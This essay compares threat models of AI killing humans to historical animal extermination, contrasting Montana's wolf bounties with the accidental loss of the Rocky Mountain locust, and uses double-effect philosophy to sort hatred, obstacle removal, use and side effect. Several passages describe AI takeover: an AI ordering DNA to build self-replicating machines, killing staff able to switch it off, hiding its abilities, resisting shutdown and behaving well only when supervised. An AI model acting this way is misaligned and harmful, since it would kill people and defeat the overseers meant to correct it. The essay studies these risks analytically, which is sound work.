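# Deliberate Extermination and Indifferent Destruction as Models of the AI Threat to Humans

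## Two ways humans have wiped out animals, and the AI claim they illustrate

Deliberate extermination and indifferent destruction are two models of how a powerful artificial intelligence might kill people. Both come from the history of what people have done to other animals.

In the late nineteenth century, governments in the American West paid bounties to hunters who brought in a wolf's pelt or scalp as proof of a kill. The purpose of the policy was to kill wolves, because they killed cattle and sheep and ranchers wanted them gone.

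In the same decades, settlers ploughed river valleys along the Rocky Mountains to grow crops. The Rocky Mountain locust, a grasshopper that formed enormous swarms over the Great Plains, laid its eggs in the soil of some of those valleys. The ploughing probably drove the species extinct; the last live specimens date from 1902. The farmers did not intend this and did not know they had done it.

People who write about the dangers of AI usually treat the ploughed valley as the better model of the threat. They claim that an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone without hating anyone, because it had other uses for the things people need to live. The best-known statement of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep such systems from doing harm.

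### Where the claim comes from

Yudkowsky wrote, "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you ..." The sentence first appeared in print in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also covered nuclear weapons and particle accelerators. Yudkowsky (2006) had already sent a draft of the chapter to several mailing lists for comment, in an email titled *Two draft papers*. The email presented the draft as the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that would choose not to hurt humanity.

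In the chapter, the sentence comes at the end of a thought experiment. Yudkowsky imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, so that a year of thinking took 31 seconds. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that come back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. After perhaps a week, the AI can rearrange matter on a very large scale, potentially throughout the solar system. Yudkowsky admitted that the details were guesswork. The claim about motive rests on the next step, which is that rearranging matter on that scale would kill people unless the AI took what happened to them into account. The AI could therefore kill people without hating them.

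A wolf does appear on the same page of Bostrom and Cirkovic, but for a different purpose. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works or how it is made, and Yudkowsky suggested that people might be in the same position towards a much smarter AI. The comparison is about power and does not explain why someone would shoot at the wolf.

The wording that now circulates differs slightly from the printed one, but the meaning is the same. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and MIRI both quote it as "does not hate you, nor does it love you".

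Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the claim to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like present techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes their prediction of a mind seeking "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes", with little use for people. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, they wrote that the AI would not resent what its makers asked of it, but would steer towards something that looks pointless to humans, and "Our extinction would be a side effect." Soares also used the phrase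 "side effect" in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

"Side effect" and "atoms that it can use" describe slightly different things. An AI that took people apart for their atoms would gain something from their bodies, as a whaler gains oil from a whale. If people died because the AI's factories had overheated the planet, it would gain nothing from their deaths, just as the farmer in the locust's valley gained nothing from the locusts' deaths. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, separates these routes and places Yudkowsky's sentence under the taking of resources. It also lists competition for control. People might build a second superintelligence with different goals, so an AI that could easily eliminate its rivals would probably do so. That would be much closer to the wolf bounty than to the plough, even without hatred. The usual claim that AI would be indifferent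 therefore already includes some deliberate killing.

Writers nevertheless draw their comparisons almost entirely from land clearing. MIRI likens people to the crabgrass at a construction site. The campaign group PauseAI, in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, points to the animals whose habitats people have destroyed without hating them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) uses orangutans, noting that most people would like them to thrive, other things being equal, but that people clear the forest anyway because they want the land more. People therefore give the orangutan's survival a little weight, though too little to spare its forest, whereas indifference strictly means giving it no weight at all.

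### Four terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term in their book because people disagree so much about what it means. A superintelligence would count as an AGI, but an AGI might be no smarter than a capable human, so a claim about superintelligence may not hold for every AGI. For example, an AGI that people could still defeat might have reasons to fight them that an unbeatable one would lack.

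*Misalignment* means that an AI pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. It can arise because developers train a modern AI instead of writing its goals into it directly. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and the resulting goal may only resemble the intended one. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of chatbots that flatter their users. Training rewarded answers that people liked, and people like some answers that do not help them. A misaligned AI need not be malicious, and one with little power may be only a nuisance.

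*Takeover* means that AI systems seize effectively all power against their builders' intentions. People could in principle survive it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments on the essay that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but he put the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. Soares answered that the essay was meant only to explain why an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI would lack all concern for people.

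A *humanlike AGI* is an AGI motivated by built-in drives modelled on human social instincts, such as pleasure in a friend's happiness or the wish to be admired. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces such drives, has described what they might look like in an AI. A chatbot sounds like a person because it learns from human writing, but a system can learn to predict what people say without having these drives. *Book Review*, a long commentary on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes with approval a passage in which they say that training an AI to predict human language need not make its internal thinking humanlike.

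### What depends on the pattern

A planned extermination and a careless one could leave the same number dead, but they would differ in who was in danger first, what anyone could notice beforehand, and what would help.

A bounty is paid for killing particular kinds of animals. An AGI that killed people because they stood in its way would probably also be selective, beginning with those best placed to stop it, such as the staff who could switch it off, the officials who could order them to, and perhaps the engineers at a laboratory close to building a rival. A fisherman on a remote island might be safe for a long time, or permanently, if the AGI saw no threat in him. Ploughing kills animals whether or not they are in the way. MIRI suggests that waste products and heat from an AI's building projects could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, which would kill the fisherman along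 with the engineers and anyone who had cooperated with the AI from the start. An AGI that hated people and wanted them to suffer, however, might have a reason to keep some of them alive.

The warning signs would also differ. An AI that killed people deliberately would need a plan to do so. Investigators could look for that plan in its reasoning, or look for conduct that fits one, such as concealing its abilities, resisting shutdown or treating its overseers as opponents. They might well miss the plan, since a capable AGI would have every reason to hide it. A careless AI would leave them less evidence. It might be courteous throughout, and its reasoning would contain no ill will for them to find. A better test would be whether the prospect of harming bystanders ever changed what it did.

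People who are in danger because they obstruct an AGI can in principle stop obstructing it or deter it from attacking them. The locust could do neither when farmers ploughed the land where it bred. It needed farmers who knew where it laid its eggs and gave its survival some weight. Getting an AGI to pay more attention to people might therefore help a good deal if the danger was carelessness, but it could make matters worse if the AGI had come to regard people as enemies.

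### Social instincts and the third answer

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI with alien goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to their book, Carlsmith agrees that people would find it harder to predict how less humanlike motives apply in a given case, but considers this a separate concern from the book's central argument. If the builders of an AGI gave it social instincts like ours, would it be more likely to exterminate people on purpose, as ranchers and governments exterminated wolves, or to destroy them without concern, as settlers destroyed the locust?

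We cannot answer this from the two animal cases alone, because humans were responsible for both. The ranchers and settlers had all the human social instincts, including sympathy, but those instincts did not stop the bounties or lead anyone to check the soil for eggs.

A third possibility is that the AGI would care about people and spare or protect them. Soares illustrates this with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. The horses that remain without an economic use are kept because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that cared about people and enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make from their parts would not kill them. Soares thinks we should aim for such an AI, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

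Yudkowsky and Soares are even more doubtful about a small amount of care that arises by luck. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, they point out that even conservationists might eliminate mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that was fond of people might likewise keep a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. They also doubt that an AI would come to care about people just because the idea appeared in its training data. Humans do pick up all kinds of small concerns from their surroundings, but this seems to them like a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal ancestry.

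That last reason for doubt is weaker for a humanlike AGI, because its builders would be trying to reproduce instincts of that sort. But even if they succeeded, the AGI might not be kind. Humans also hold grudges, despise outsiders and seek revenge, and it is unclear whether anyone could copy human sympathy without copying these traits too.

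## How to tell hatred, obstacle removal, use and side effect apart

When people ask whether a dangerous AI would be hostile or indifferent, they are usually asking two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is what the AI would feel about the people it killed, and the second is whether and how their deaths would help its plans.

In *Nonresponsible Killers*, the moral philosopher McMahan (2018) imagines a soldier in a just war who is attacked by a boy of about twelve. Kidnappers have drugged the boy and lied to him about the enemy, and he will kill the soldier unless the soldier kills him first. McMahan argues that it is normally wrong to kill someone like this to save a single life. But a soldier who did shoot might feel only pity. He would kill the boy deliberately, to remove a threat to his own life, and without hatred.

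An agent with a bad attitude can also behave harmlessly. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a surgeon who could save five patients by taking the organs of a sixth. He would have few qualms about doing it, and refrains only because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague who would disapprove is present. An AI that behaved well only under supervision would be in the same position.

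Hostility, indifference and care are attitudes, while obstacle removal, use and side-effect destruction describe how harm fits into a plan. An agent with any of these attitudes might do any of the three, though one that cared would do so less readily. Hatred is a special case because the attitude supplies the goal, which is to harm the victim.

### Quinn's distinctions

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) explains the part that harm plays in a plan, as part of a defense of a version of the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In the usual illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while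 a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The number of deaths may be the same, but only the terror bomber's plan requires the civilians to be there.

Quinn called the terror bomber's conduct *direct* harmful agency, in which the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement contributes to their harm. In *indirect* harmful agency, either the agent has no such purpose for the victims, or the involvement he intends for them does not contribute to their harm. The tactical bomber's conduct is indirect because he has no purpose for the civilians.

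Quinn then divided direct agency into two kinds. In *opportunistic* agency, the agent benefits from the victim's presence, whereas in *eliminative* agency, the agent "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". He suggested that people might find opportunistic killing harder to justify. McMahan points out that the victim's death can be a means to the killer's end in both cases, but that only a killer who uses the victim needs the victim to be there.

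In McMahan's example, the distinction between elimination and side effect depends on a single movement. Someone running from a murderer comes to a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker on it. If he shakes the bridge to make her fall, he eliminates an obstacle. If he runs across, knowing that this will shake her off but ready to leap over her if she hangs on, he kills her as a side effect. We can add an opportunistic version in which he seizes the hiker and holds her up as a shield, so that he would have been worse off if she had stayed at home.

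Quinn used these distinctions for a moral purpose, to determine which killings need the stronger justification. They also help predict whom an AGI would harm and what might stop it.

### What the agent knew

American criminal law sorts killings partly by what the killer knew or intended. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, has four grades of culpability. A person acts *purposely* if he consciously aims to cause the result, and *knowingly* if he is practically certain that he will cause it. He acts *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if he should have noticed such a risk but didn't.

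Hatred is not one of the grades. A contract killer who feels nothing about his victim acts purposely, just as a jealous husband might. Indifference does not excuse a killer under the Code either. Purposeful and knowing killings are both murder, and so is a reckless killing that shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life".

Killing to remove an obstacle is normally purposeful. Killing through use may be purposeful or only knowing, since a whaler who could get the oil from a living whale might not care whether it died. Side-effect destruction can be knowing, reckless, negligent or without fault. The farmers who ploughed the locust's valleys were negligent at most, because they had little reason to suspect that ploughing a few valleys could wipe out an insect that came in such enormous swarms.

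If a superintelligent AI's factories were going to overheat the planet, it would almost certainly have worked out that people would die, so it would kill them knowingly. An engineer who floods a valley after reading a survey of its wildlife is therefore a better model than the ploughed valley. Someone inspecting the AI's reasoning might find no plan to kill people, but they could still find a forecast that people would die, followed by a decision to carry on. A less capable AGI might make no such forecast and cause the same kind of harm through recklessness or negligence.

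### Three tests

We can tell the four patterns apart by asking three questions. If the victims moved away for good, without burdening the agent, would it still have a reason to harm them? Would it still have a reason if they stayed where they were but lost all power to harm or obstruct it? And what would protect them?

| Pattern | If the victims moved away at no cost | If they became harmless | What would protect them |
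| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hatred | Not content: it wants them to suffer or die wherever they are | Not content: they would only be easier to hurt | Staying out of reach, being able to hit back, or a change in how the agent feels |
| Obstacle removal | Content, if it could be sure they would not return or interfere from a distance | Content, if it could be sure they would stay harmless | Ceasing to obstruct in a way the agent can check, or making an attack too costly |
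| Use | Not content: it would lose what it wanted from them | Not content: it would still want their bodies or labour | A cheaper substitute, or being worth more alive and unharmed |
| Side effect | Content, though it would gain nothing from their leaving | Content, but the danger would remain because they were never in its way | Getting out of the path of the activity, or giving the agent a reason to change it |

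The clearest way to tell obstacle removal from a side effect is to ask whether becoming harmless to the AGI might save people. Surrender might save them from an AGI that was killing them because they could switch it off, but not from one whose factories were overheating the planet.

Someone who hates his victims and someone who uses them both still have a reason to kill victims who move away or become harmless. A substitute for what the victims provide removes that reason only for the one who uses them. A whaler who can buy cheaper oil elsewhere has no reason to hunt whales, but a man who hates whales still does.

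A single act may not provide enough evidence to place it in the table. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a man who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. In one version, he ignores a one-in-a-million chance of lightning. In another, he stands to inherit and hopes lightning will kill his uncle. Lightning kills the uncle in both versions. A witness could not tell the two nephews apart from that evening alone, but might begin to if one of them repeatedly sent his uncle on errands during thunderstorms.

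### Hard cases

The physicist Stephen Hawking compared people facing a superintelligent AI to ants whose hill lies in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric dam. The water will cover the hill, but the reservoir would fill just as well with or without the ants. Their deaths are therefore a side effect, even if the engineers know the flood will kill them. If the ants had nested in the trench for the foundations and a crew had to poison them before pouring concrete, that would be obstacle removal, though the engineers might feel the same about the ants in both cases.

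Smallpox is a purer case of planned extermination. The virus killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Health workers tracked down outbreaks and vaccinated people around them until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Some of the workers may have said they hated smallpox, but the campaign did not depend on hatred, and a virus cannot suffer. The virus could not move away, because it has no natural host except people, but it could be made harmless, and the governments of the United States and Russia still keep samples in two secure laboratories. People who wanted to destroy the virus for its own sake would have destroyed those samples too. With the virus no longer an obstacle, governments have put off destroying them, largely because scientists still want to use them for research.

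Nineteen researchers, including ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists, considered whether people should ever deliberately drive an animal species to extinction. They concluded in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins et al., 2025) that this might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

Their leading candidate was the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae burrow into living animals and eat their flesh. People have eliminated it from North America by rearing huge numbers of the flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from planes. Wild females that mate with sterile males leave no offspring. This method would probably cost too much across most of South America, but genetic changes that kill female larvae could make it cheaper and more effective.

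The proposal was motivated mainly by sympathy, not hatred. In *Gene editing, extinction and ethics* (ASU News, 2025), Kaebnick said that most of the authors were moved by the suffering of domestic animals. Sympathy for one set of animals can therefore be a reason to exterminate another. The authors also admitted that a dislike of parasites, or a low opinion of flies, might be influencing people's willingness to exterminate them.

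For decades, people in North America were content to have the screwworm gone from their own region. Then it returned to parts of Central America where it had been eliminated. Kaebnick and colleagues note that this resurgence suggests only complete eradication would be permanent. An agent that only wants to clear an obstacle may start with one region and later want the whole species dead, without becoming any more hostile, because it no longer expects the obstacle to stay away. The screwworm cannot become harmless, since it must feed on living flesh to survive.

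The malaria mosquito can be made harmless, at least in principle. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, and the authors thought the case for eradicating the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* was arguably even stronger than the case for eradicating the screwworm. But the effort is aimed at the malaria parasite, and the mosquito matters because it carries that parasite. Vaccines, bed nets and better health care can interrupt the parasite's life cycle. Scientists might also make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite by using a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a population because nearly all offspring inherit it. The authors therefore saw no need to decide in favour of wiping out the mosquito. Someone who still insisted on killing every mosquito after they had all become harmless would need a motive other than preventing malaria.

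Their third case, rats and mice on islands, combines two patterns. The rodents threaten endangered birds, and a gene drive that produced too many animals of one sex could eliminate them locally. There is a very slight risk that a modified rat would leave the island and spread the change across the species. Killing the island rats would be obstacle removal. If the species then died out everywhere, that would be a side effect, and a reckless one if the scientists had consciously taken an unjustifiable risk. The authors would be willing to eliminate the rats on an island, but they give the survival of rats some weight and reject even the local killing if the risk of global extinction is more than negligible.

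### The bison

In the nineteenth century, people killed the American bison for different reasons. Commercial hunters wanted the hides, which makes their killing a case of use. In the early 1870s, tanners found a way to turn bison skin into tough leather, some of which went into belts for factory machines, and hunters shot so many animals that they often left the meat to rot. The hunters would have been dismayed if the herds had moved out of reach, and they gained nothing from the animals being harmless. A cheaper source of leather would have protected the bison better than any change in their behaviour.

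Some officials and army officers had another reason to welcome the slaughter. The peoples of the Plains lived largely on bison, and without the herds they would find it harder to stay off the reservations. Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote in the early 1870s that he would not seriously regret the bison's disappearance, because of its effect on the Indians. Historians disagree about how much official encouragement added to a slaughter that the hide trade was already driving. By the mid-1880s only a few hundred wild bison remained, and wolves that had fed on the herds were turning to cattle.

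For an official who thought like Delano, the people of the Plains were the obstacle and the bison were their supplies. He would have lost this reason for wanting the bison gone if the herds had moved out of Plains hunters' reach or if the Plains peoples had stopped resisting, and the bison could bring about neither. An AGI fighting a rival AI might likewise kill the engineers who kept the rival running, although it had no quarrel with them and might have spared them in peacetime.

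### Being used for one's atoms

By the tests in the table, the AI in Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms would be using people, since it would lose something if they left. Their deaths would not be a side effect. Yudkowsky could still be right that the AI would be indifferent to them, because indifference is an attitude it could have toward people it uses.

How much people's bodies would matter to such an AI depends on what it was collecting. All the people alive weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, so an AI dismantling the whole planet would have almost as much material without them. Their atoms might end up in its machines, as an ant's body may end up in an earth dam, but the AI would not have set out to collect them. An AI that pursued fleeing people for the carbon in their bodies would be using them in the full sense. People could protect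 themselves by directing it to a better source of carbon, if it was willing to be directed.

### Can anyone separate what is intended from what is foreseen?

Philosophers call a long-standing objection to distinctions of this kind the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot illustrated it with a party of explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) recounts that Foot imagined the explorers pleading that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought this ridiculous, but admitted that it was hard to say exactly where to draw the line.

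Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead until the war ends. If they all got up unhurt after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. McMahan explains that if an agent intends only what his plan strictly requires, hardly any killing would count as intended, since hardly any plan strictly requires that someone be dead. Someone could make the same excuse for an AGI that destroyed every human brain to avoid being switched off, by saying that it needed people only to stop interfering and that their deaths were a side effect.

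Quinn designed his version to avoid this difficulty. It is enough that the agent deliberately involves the victims for his own purposes and that they are harmed as a result, even if he does not intend their death or anything very close to it. The terror bomber certainly intends his bombs to explode on the civilians. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) base their own defence of the doctrine on Quinn's distinction.

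Others have tried to say when a harm is too close to what someone intends to count as a mere side effect. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, distinguishes between causing a state of affairs and constituting it. For the man in the cave, being in small pieces constitutes being dead rather than causing it later. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, argues that a rational person cannot intend to dismember a man without also intending to kill him, but concedes that nobody has turned this sense of closeness into a precise standard. He also argues that a person can directly intend harm without desiring it in any ordinary sense. If he is right, an AGI could target people without wanting them to suffer.

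Fischer and his co-authors found cases that Quinn's definition seems to misclassify. In one, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing nearby and that one of them will kill Sam. Quinn's definition makes this direct agency, because Jack deliberately sends Sam away and Sam dies as a result. To Fischer and his co-authors, it looks like the tactical bomber's kind of killing. More exactly, Jack removes an obstacle on purpose, and Sam's death is a side effect of how he does it. Jack would have been content for Sam to arrive safely. An AGI that drove people off land it wanted, without caring whether they survived the journey, would be doing the same thing.

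They also object that the distinction does not track how bad an act is. Suppose someone saves valuable books from a bomb by sending Mary, who doesn't know about it, to carry off the box it is in. Or suppose he carries the bomb to the table where she is working and leaves it there. Quinn counts only the first as direct agency, but the second seems no easier to justify. This is a good objection to Quinn's moral claim, but the distinction can still be useful for prediction, because different things would save Mary in each case. A robot could carry the box in her place, but she would have to be somewhere else to be safe from the bomb on her table.

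The Stanford Encyclopedia's article reports that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged. It also describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto one worker seems merely to foresee his death if the aim is to save five people, but seems to intend it if the aim is to save a rare wildflower. Disapproval may also influence whether people call human extinction a "side effect" of an AI's plans.

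Asking what would happen if the victims left avoids some of this trouble. If the fat man got free, the explorers would put down the dynamite, so he was an obstacle however we describe their intention. But the answer can be uncomfortable, as in a case from Mark Johnston that Delaney discusses. An enemy in a fortress will surrender on seeing nuclear explosions over its cities on a screen, but cannot see whether anyone has died. Most people would call the bombing terrorism, yet the bomber would be content if every civilian had left unnoticed, so by the tests in the table their deaths are a side effect. That may be the wrong basis for judging the bomber, but it correctly implies that a secret evacuation would save the civilians.

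## Campaigns to exterminate wolves and other animals

Wolves once lived in almost every part of what is now the United States. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had killed nearly all the wolves in the lower 48 states, leaving a small population in northern Minnesota and Michigan. Bounty ledgers, laws, ranchers' letters and government bulletins survive from the campaign, so we can check fairly closely whether the people behind it hated wolves, and whether it would have happened without that hatred.

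Colonists began paying for dead wolves almost as soon as they arrived. *The History of the Eradication of the Wolf in Montana* (Curnow, 1969) places North America's first bounty law in Plymouth Colony in 1630, while The New York Review of Books' *The Lost Wolves of New England* reports one in the neighbouring Massachusetts Bay Colony that same year. Every colony eventually had a bounty. The colonists were worried about their livestock, which, according to PBS's *Wolf Wars*, often grazed unprotected at the edges of settlements. They were not much afraid for their own lives, because American wolves very rarely killed people and most of those that did had rabies.

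### Pelts, poison and bounties in Montana

For most of the nineteenth century, white people in Montana made no organised attempt to get rid of wolves. From about 1860 to 1885, men known as wolfers killed them for their skins. A wolfer would kill a buffalo every three or four miles, put strychnine in the carcass and ride back every day or two to skin whatever had died beside it. Curnow reports up to a hundred dead wolves at a single bait. A pelt sold for about $2.50 in 1873, and a wolfer could make $1,000 to $1,500 in an average winter. The wolfers, some of them steamboat hands and teamsters who needed winter work, used wolves as a source of income and would not have wanted them to leave.

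Then hunters destroyed the buffalo, ranchers moved cattle onto the same grass, and the wolves began eating cattle. Montana's legislature passed its first wolf bounty in 1883. Four years later it added ground squirrels and prairie dogs to the bounty law, and within nine months hunters had claimed bounties on more than 900,000 of them, at a cost of $61,721. The alarmed governor called a special session, and the legislators repealed the whole law, including the wolf bounty.

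Ranchers spent the next few years trying to get the wolf bounty back. They succeeded in 1891 and then kept asking for more.

| Year of the law | Payment per wolf | Wolves that hunters turned in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1895 | $3 | 5,866 in 1896 |
| 1899 | $5 for an adult, $2 for a pup | 3,832 in 1900 |
| 1901 | $5 for either | 1,403 adults and 3,938 pups in nine months |
| 1903 | $5 for an adult, $3 for a pup | 1,339 adults and 1,446 pups in the first year |
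| 1905 | $10 for an adult | 1,743 in 1906 |
| 1911 | $15 for an adult | 1,233 in 1912 |

The 1901 law probably did the most damage to the wolves. Until then, hunters had mostly poisoned adults, and a surviving pair could replace them with a litter of four to six pups. Once a pup was worth as much as an adult, hunters searched for dens in the spring, when the pack could not move away, and one man sent his small son into a den to fetch the pups.

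Between 1883 and 1918, Montana paid $342,764 in bounties for 80,730 wolves, or a little over $4 each. Ranchers probably spent about the same amount on private bounties, which reached $50 a wolf in one district. Some of these wolves would have died without any bounty, and some of the claims were fraudulent.

It is harder to show that bounties alone could have exterminated wolves. Wyoming paid bounties on 20,819 wolves over eleven years, yet Bailey (1907), in *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves*, found no marked decline there. Bailey, a federal naturalist, thought wolves were as common in the upper Green River Valley in 1906 as thirteen years earlier.

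### Infecting wolves with mange

In 1905, Montana's legislature ordered the state veterinarian, M. E. Knowles, to infect wolves and coyotes with sarcoptic mange, a parasitic disease that makes animals itch, lose their hair and sometimes die. The law called for at least six wolves and six coyotes in each of eight counties. A local stock owner would keep them until they were thoroughly infected, then release them in six directions, at least eight miles out, so they would spread the disease.

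Nobody was certain the disease would stay in wolves and coyotes. Montana's sheep had recently had an outbreak of another kind of mange, and the federal Bureau of Animal Industry warned that Knowles's experiment might endanger livestock. He continued until at least 1916. Curnow thinks the experiment had little effect on the wolves, because packs defend their territories against strangers and a sick wolf would usually die before meeting many others.

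Curnow presents the scheme as evidence of how bitter the stockmen had become, since wolf numbers were already falling. That may be right, but Knowles had assured them that only members of the dog family could catch this kind of mange, so a rancher who believed him had no reason to think he was risking his herd. Wallis Huidekoper, a prominent cattleman who had lost a lot of stock to wolves, criticised the experiment in 1916 because he could find no good evidence that it worked. He recommended using traps, guns and poison and destroying dens instead.

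### The federal hunters

Bailey's agency, the federal Biological Survey, took up the work. Writers give different dates for its founding because it changed its name twice. *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey, 1885-1940* (Mastroni 2012) traces it to 1885, when Congress provided $5,000 for research on birds within the Department of Agriculture. It became the Division of Biological Survey in 1896 and the Bureau of Biological Survey in 1905. So 1885 is the right founding date, but PBS is wrong to use the agency's later name for that year.

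The Survey began as a research agency, not an extermination agency. Its first chief, C. Hart Merriam, wanted to map where the continent's plants and animals lived. He justified the expense by telling farmers which species helped or hurt them, and his staff cut open the stomachs of dead animals to find out. From this research, the Survey judged that crows, hawks, skunks and weasels did more good than harm. By 1902 it was helping settlers poison prairie dogs, though Merriam had misgivings because so little was known about the animals.

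Wolves became a federal concern partly because ranchers argued that the new federal forest reserves were breeding grounds from which wolves raided the surrounding country. When the Forest Service asked the Survey to investigate, Bailey mapped twenty dens in western Wyoming and found that wolves bred mainly in open foothills below the edge of the reserves. He still wrote the ranchers a manual on trapping, poisoning and finding dens. He said he aimed to reduce the wolves until they were no longer a serious menace to stock, and he did not expect anyone to exterminate them on the western range in the near future.

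According to *American Wildlife Policy and Environmental Ideology* (Dunlap, 1986), Congress paid for a trial of federal predator control in 1914 and began regular funding in 1915. The Survey started with $125,000, and its hunters killed 1,095 wolves nationwide in the first year. Few wolves were left in Montana by then. A later Survey poster put the total killed since 1915 at more than 3,849, but Kramer's *Disease, poison controlled wolves* gives nearly 70,000 for the Survey and its successor, a figure that presumably covers a much longer period.

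Freelance wolfers were also poisoning carcasses in Yellowstone National Park by 1877, and in 1880 the park's superintendent reported that they had nearly exterminated its wolves and coyotes for their hides. Some wolves survived or came back. The National Park Service counts at least 136 killed in the park between 1914 and 1926, this time under government policy. PBS and Kramer both date the end of Yellowstone's wolves to 1926, while Curnow says the killing continued until 1933. The earlier date is probably that of the last recorded kill.

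### What the campaign's supporters wanted

The main motive for these campaigns was to protect livestock. Predators did kill livestock, but the ranchers' figures are unreliable. In 1894, a Montana state bureau asked stockmen how many animals they had lost to predators. Stockmen in every county reported losses of at least 2%, even where wolves were nearly extinct. The average reported loss was 22.5% of calves, and in Yellowstone County it was 51.66%. Curnow points out that the industry could not have survived such losses for more than a year or two. Yet it was growing, and Montana's cattle shipments rose from 167,662 in 1888 to 306,460 in 1895. The reports of enormous losses stopped after the legislature passed the 1895 bounty.

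Federal estimates could be just as doubtful. Bailey suggested that four wolves in one part of New Mexico each killed about a hundred cattle a year, worth at least $1,000. At that rate, the 5,866 wolves that Montana's hunters turned in during 1896 would have killed almost 600,000 cattle a year, nearly twice as many as the state shipped.

The bounty could still have been rational despite Bailey's exaggeration. If he was wrong by a factor of twenty, and a wolf did only $50 of damage a year, a rancher would still have been glad to have it killed for $5. At those prices, ranchers had a financial reason to want wolves dead even if they did not hate them.

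The stockmen also had a practical reason to want every wolf gone, since a few survivors could repopulate a range within several years, as the screwworm did when it returned to parts of Central America. Curnow writes that the stockmen "blindly demanded total eradication". He may be right that they were blind, but the demand alone does not prove it.

The pattern of support for the bounty is better evidence. In 1901, Montana began taxing all livestock to pay for it. The ranchers who complained most were in the Gallatin, Madison and Bitterroot valleys, where wolves were no longer much of a threat. Mine owners worried about their own taxes, and legislatures they dominated refused to fund wolf bounties in 1889 and 1893. These people had presumably grown up with the same stories about wolves as everyone else. They lost interest in killing wolves when it stopped being worth the money, as we would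 expect of people removing an obstacle.

Protecting game was a weaker motive on the ranges, though Bailey put it in the title of his bulletin. He wrote that wolves relied on cattle for food far more than on game. Protecting game mattered most in Yellowstone, where the park's managers wanted plenty of elk and deer for visitors to see. They probably overestimated the harm wolves did. A study of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, later found that wolves killed only 7.8% of the moose they chased, and that all the observed victims were less than a year old or more than five. After Yellowstone's wolves were gone, rangers spent decades shooting and trapping elk because there were too many.

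People who killed wolves often did it for the bounty. In 1894, a sheep herder in Montana told Bailey that wolves howled around his camp every night and killed some of his sheep. He left them alone because there was no bounty at the time, so any hatred he felt for wolves was not enough to make him kill them without pay.

Paying by the pelt also set the hunters' interests apart from the state's. The state wanted to protect calves, but it paid for dead wolves, so hunters brought in wolves that they had killed in other states. Careless inspectors sometimes paid for domestic dogs or paid twice for the same skin. Developers have a similar problem when they train a chatbot to win users' approval and it learns to flatter them.

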